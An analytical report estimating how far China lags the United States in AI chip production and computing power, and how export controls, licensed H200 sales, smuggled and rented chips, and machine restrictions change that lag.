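Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres abroad, which would shorten the lag in the computing power they can use. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this rented capacity because it covers only chips that physically entered China. Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips and also leave out rented capacity, because they assign rented chips to the cloud company.

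American companies also own chips abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American share by ownership must be higher than 71 percent, because smaller American cloud companies and AI developers also own chips.

Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and it may take weeks or months more before the chips are running in a data centre. This delay affects both countries, so it changes the lag only if one of them is much slower to install its chips.

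Software would add about four months to Huawei's production lag if every Ascend chip fell as far short of its specifications as DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C does. The effect on China's installed stock would be smaller because much of it is Nvidia chips.

### Public statements about the gap

ASML's Christophe Fouquet gives the longest estimate of any industry leader, 10 to 15 years for advanced chip technology. The shortest estimates are for AI models. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that the gap could reach nine months. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, forecast a gap of three to six months.

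| Who | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 10–15 years | Chipmaking technology without EUV |
| People familiar with CXMT | 3–5 years | High-bandwidth memory |
| Epoch AI | 3–4 years | Speed of Huawei's chips |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's estimates | About 3 years | Computing power produced in 2026 |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's estimates | About 2 years | Installed computing power |
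| Ahmed | Up to 9 months | AI models |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | AI models |
| AI Futures Project | 3–6 months | AI models |

All but the last few rows can be true at once. A country can be more than ten years behind in lithography but only three years behind in computing power if it uses older machines intensively and buys foreign parts. Its models can be only months behind if its developers make good use of the chips they have.

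AI Futures Project explains Chinese models' short lag behind American ones partly by how each country divides its chips among companies. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China put its entire 10 percent of the world's computing power into one project, that project would match the upper estimate for OpenAI.

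China hasn't concentrated its chips to that extent, so the way chips are divided among companies can't fully explain why its models are so close. By these figures, OpenAI has 5 to 10 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, which is equivalent to a lag of about two years. Chinese developers have presumably made up most of the difference by using their chips more efficiently and by learning from American models. One way to learn from them is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies are now trying to stop it.

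In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing power. His prediction about models was somewhat too optimistic for China. The distinction between model quality and computing power still matters, because a country with more chips can serve more users and run more experiments even if its models are only equally good.

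Two statements from chip companies are harder to convert into years because neither specifies a measure. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that "China is right behind us", which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disputes. His claim could be roughly right about AI models or chip design, but not about the amount of computing power China produces. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's admission a year later that it couldn't meet demand.

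Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, set a 2028 goal as a share of the supply chain, which can't be converted into years. The Commerce Department's count of 200,000 chips in 2025 equals about 160,000 H100e if all were 910Cs. The formula then gives a lag of 4.3 years, compared with 3.0 for Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000. This difference comes from conflicting estimates of how many chips Huawei made, so using the same measure doesn't remove it, as it does for the difference between Fouquet's figure and Epoch AI's.

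## How export policy changes the forecasts

Governments changed the export rules several times in 2026, and Congress may tighten them again within weeks. Rules on finished AI chips can change China's supply of computing power within months, while rules on chipmaking machines take years to affect how many chips China can make.

### The rules in December 2026

| Goods or service | American and allied rules | Chinese policy |
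|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips | Case-by-case licences, with a volume limit and a 25% tariff | Case-by-case import licences |
| Blackwell and stronger chips | Presumption of refusal | — |
| HBM sold by itself | American licence, also for Korean makers | — |
| American chips rented abroad | American licence above a size limit | Beijing has told companies to keep their use of Nvidia chips abroad |
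| EUV machines | No sales to China | State project to build its own |
| Immersion DUV machines | Dutch licences for advanced models; some older ones still on sale | At least half the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese |
| Other chipmaking machines | American limits, which Japan matches only in part | Same rule as for DUV |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200 exports to China possible, but with conditions. It requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and it requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

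China decides separately which of these chips may enter. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped selling H200s to China. Nvidia's revenue forecasts no longer include these sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

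South Korea's memory makers must follow the American limits on HBM because those limits also cover foreign goods made with American technology. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, Samsung and SK Hynix also need American licences, which they must now renew every year, to send chipmaking tools to their factories in China.

Three bills in Congress would turn parts of this system into law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that they are set to join the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Scott had not signalled support for such measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

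The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips after they leave the United States. A third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines.

### Chips sold under licence

The January rule limits H200 exports to China to half the volume of the chip sold for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow between 787,000 and a million H200s. Each counts as one H100e because it has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, though its memory is faster.

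Far fewer H200s have arrived in China. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in its third quarter. At the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports for Chinese buyers, that would be about 90,000 H200s.

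Chinese policy explains much of the gap between the chips Washington allows China to buy and the chips China imports. IFP found that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, so low demand does not explain the gap. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A forecast that assumes China will import everything Washington allows will therefore overestimate imports.

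How much a million H200s would shorten China's lag depends on how many chips China makes itself. IFP says the shipment would be about four times China's own output in 2026, which implies that China will make 250,000 H100e that year. Assuming American growth of 2.5 times a year, adding a million to that would shorten the lag by 21 months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China will make about 1.25 million H100e in 2026, in which case the same shipment would shorten the lag by eight months.

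McGuire considered a larger sale, of 3 million H200s in 2026, and estimated that it would give China a boost of two to three years, the time Chinese factories would need to reach the same level by themselves. The sale would shorten China's compute lag by less, about 16 months on Epoch AI's estimates, because American output grows faster than China's.

Sales to China can also reduce American supply. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which use the same memory stacks, and that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. But that loss would hardly affect the lag. Making a million new H200s for China would reduce American supply by 1.7 million H100e, about 7 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or about one month's production. Selling H200s that Nvidia already has in stock would reduce it less, since few American buyers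 seem to want them at current prices.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's installed computing power. Without them, China would be about five months further behind. Better enforcement wouldn't undo that gain quickly, because the chips already smuggled will keep working for years.

Tracking could make new smuggling harder. Faisal reports that Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for American audits. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

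Rented computing abroad may be the larger channel. The November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked to share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips would be much more useful for answering users' requests than for training, because developers train leading models on many thousands of chips working together.

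Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists exemptions, including one for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

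No public source gives the number of chips Chinese companies rent. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and that some of this training may have happened outside China. It also cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per B300, that money would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e.

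This is a very rough guide to Chinese use, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and some of the lost sales would be to customers with no Chinese users. But even half of the lower figure would exceed everything China's own companies make in 2026.

Chinese companies could also buy chips for their own subsidiaries abroad. For about a year, exporters had reason to believe they could ship to these subsidiaries without a licence. BIS (2026) told them in May that they needed one, but let existing data centres keep running. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips were shipped this way. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated, so renting was probably more important than buying, at least until then.

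### Smuggled memory

Smuggled HBM adds less to China's computing power than smuggled chips do. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include about 160,000 H100e of Ascend chips that Huawei could not have made without smuggled HBM. That figure counts chips made with stockpiled memory that Huawei still had because it used smuggled HBM in 2025. Without these Ascends, China's lag would be only about two months longer.

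Much larger amounts of smuggled HBM would still leave China behind. In Epoch AI's extreme case for 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM, Huawei reaches only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia produced that much per year around April 2026, so Huawei would be about 2.7 years behind instead of five.

The table shows how much the computing power added through each channel shortens the lag if American output grows 2.5-fold a year. The row for rented chips assumes that China's own output doubles in 2027. The row for smuggled chips compares installed computing power, and the other rows compare yearly amounts.

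| Channel | Added H100e | China's H100e without it | Lag shortened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s sold in Nvidia's third quarter of 2026 | 90,000 | 1.25 million | 1 month |
| H200s at IFP's upper limit | 1 million | 1.25 million | 8 months |
| H200s in McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 1.25 million | 16 months |
| Smuggled chips up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 1.3 million | 5 months |
| Smuggled HBM, 2026 | 160,000 | 1.1 million | 2 months |
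| Chips rented abroad, 2027, from Jefferies' forecast | 2.8–3.9 million | 2.5 million | 10–12 months |

### Machines, spare parts and servicing

A chip is ready to use soon after it arrives, so a ban on chip sales reduces the buyer's new computing power almost immediately. A ban on sales of chipmaking machines only prevents later growth in production, because the buyer keeps the machines it already has and can stock up before the ban starts.

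If the president signed the MATCH Act at the end of December 2026, the first Ascend chips lost to the ban might be those due in about August 2028. Allies would have 150 days, until late May 2027, to adopt matching controls. Chinese factories would get about 18 more imported DUV machines before then, at their earlier average of 45 a year. The August 2028 estimate assumes that a machine due in June 2027 would have taken six months to install and adjust. SMIC's wafers then take eight months to become finished Ascends.

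The eventual loss could be much larger than the loss from a chip ban, because a machine keeps producing year after year. Assume that an ASML immersion machine exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, and that each 7 nm wafer needs 35 immersion exposures. The machine can then support

250 × 720 × 0.8 ÷ 35 ≈ 4,100 wafers a month

At the illustrative yields used earlier for the Ascend 950, each wafer provides about 10 H100e. One machine working only on AI chips could therefore support almost 500,000 H100e a year, equivalent to about half a million H200s. But most imported machines make other chips, and memory currently limits Huawei's output more than logic does, so an extra machine at SMIC would add few Ascends until Huawei had enough memory for them.

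The next table estimates the effect of a successful freeze on China's advanced logic capacity. It starts from Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, and assumes that SMIC's N+4 process gives 12 H100e per wafer.

| Advanced capacity after a freeze | Most H100e it could make in a year | Extra lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wspm, Nikkei Asia's upper limit for early 2026 | 2.9 million | 1.6–2.0 years |
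| 60,000 wspm, Patel and colleagues' figure for SMIC in 2026 | 8.6 million | 0.4–0.8 years |

In both rows, every advanced wafer goes to Ascend, but Huawei's phones and other companies' AI chips also need these wafers, so the real effect of a freeze on Huawei would be larger. The effect would be smaller if Chinese memory or Chinese-made lithography machines fell short of the optimistic scenario, because less logic capacity would then be wasted or lost.

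Restricting servicing could have a faster effect than restricting sales. Servicing includes repairs, software updates and training (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). If the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported from 2021 to 2024 ran 60 percent of the time instead of 80, China would lose as much running time as if it had 45 fewer machines, or about a year's imports. Chinese engineers could reduce the loss by making parts or taking them from other machines.

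Negotiators have softened this part of the bill. ASML would need US permits to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. The effect on Chinese output would depend on how many permits BIS granted.

The Dutch government opposes the bill, which could reduce ASML's sales in China. Faisal reports that China will provide about 20 percent of the company's revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. If allies don't adopt matching controls, the bill would apply American controls to their machines. At the earlier rate of imports, China could buy about 22 more DUV machines during a typical six-month delay in allied controls.

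Controls on components would also affect Chinese-made machines, because Aishengna's immersion DUV machines need Japanese parts. In the less favourable of the earlier illustrations, the 20 machines Aishengna plans to build in 2027 would support about 8,200 wafers a month, or nearly 1 million H100e a year. If Japan stopped supplying the parts, China could lose about as much yearly computing power as it would gain from a million H200s.

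### Does denial speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls create a protected market for Chinese companies. A cloud company that can't get Nvidia's chips has to buy Ascends, which gives Huawei money for research and more developers to improve its software. SMIC and Chinese toolmakers get larger orders and learn from them, and the government has a strong reason to subsidise the whole industry. Huang, whose company would have earned billions from sales to China, made a version of this case for years and said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

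The best evidence for this argument is that Chinese makers of chipmaking machines more than tripled their share of their home market in three years, after the United States restricted foreign machines. Before the controls, China had missed its targets for self-sufficiency in chips by a wide margin.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign technology, with a state lithography project as early as 2002. This shows that the effort would have continued without controls, though it might have moved more slowly. The rapid shift to Chinese machines after 2022 suggests that the controls sped up that part of the effort.

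A stronger reply is that Chinese chipmakers can't make many more AI chips even if demand rises. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and CXMT discards most of the HBM3E it makes. By Bernstein's estimates, Chinese companies would have gained only about a tenth of the sales that foreign companies lost because of the 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20.

China's refusal of most H200s also weakens the claim that American sales would end the protection, because Beijing can protect the market itself and has done so even when Washington was willing to sell. In December 2025, McGuire thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Yet Beijing still turned away most H200s after the United States offered them. It could have been holding out for Blackwell, but Feldgoise has a simpler explanation for the refusals.

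Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute:

- **Purchases of machines, by type and date.** If denial speeds up self-sufficiency, the Chinese share should rise soon after each new control, and faster for restricted machines than for similar ones that remain on sale. The level of the share is less informative, because some machines are much harder to make.
- **Idle factories and unsold chips.** If Chinese chipmakers have spare capacity, foreign sales can take business from them and slow their growth. If they are selling everything they can make, foreign sales mostly add to China's total.
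- **Ascend prices and orders when imports arrive.** Huawei's prices rose during the summer of 2026, as the first H200s reached China. That suggests the imports did not take much demand away from Huawei, although they were few and the rising cost of memory would have pushed prices up anyway.
- **Yields after a jump in orders.** More sales would help China catch up only if engineers used the extra production and money to improve yields at SMIC and CXMT. Yield figures from the same process, before and after a ban, would be better evidence than revenue.

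### When selling or withholding helps

The case for selling chips to China is that it could delay Chinese chipmakers. A million H200s at $27,000 each would cost $27 billion, more than the roughly $21 billion of AI chips that Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers to sell in 2026. Such sales could leave them with less money and fewer developers. But China would still gain computing power unless the sales delayed its own production enough to offset the imported chips.

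If China makes Q H100e a year, its output grows by a factor of c each year, and foreign companies sell it S more, the required delay in years is

d = −ln(1 − S ÷ Q) ÷ ln c

The table uses sales of 1 million H100e a year and growth of 2.2-fold a year, Huawei's average from 2024 to 2026. The figures for 2028 and 2030 include only Huawei's output.

| Chinese output without the sales | Delay needed to cancel them out |
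|---|---|
| 1.25 million H100e, 2026 | 2.0 years |
| 2 million, 2028, with Chinese HBM and more chips like the 950PR | 0.9 years |
| 12 million, 2030, optimistic memory scenario | About six weeks |

A two-year delay is implausible for 2026, because memory and manufacturing limit Chinese output much more than a lack of customers does. In McGuire's scenario of 3 million H200s, no delay would be long enough to offset the imports, which would exceed everything China makes. Importing H200s would also ease China's memory shortage. Each has 141 GB of HBM3E, so a million of them would contain as much high-bandwidth memory as about 1.5 million of the smaller version of the Ascend 950DT.

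Selling chips to China makes more sense once Chinese chipmakers have large output and need more customers. Bernstein expects Chinese supply to exceed demand in 2028, though it has already postponed that date once. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law at the end of 2026, its ban would last at least 18 months, until mid-2028. Sales before then would mostly add to China's computing power, but later sales might also slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers.
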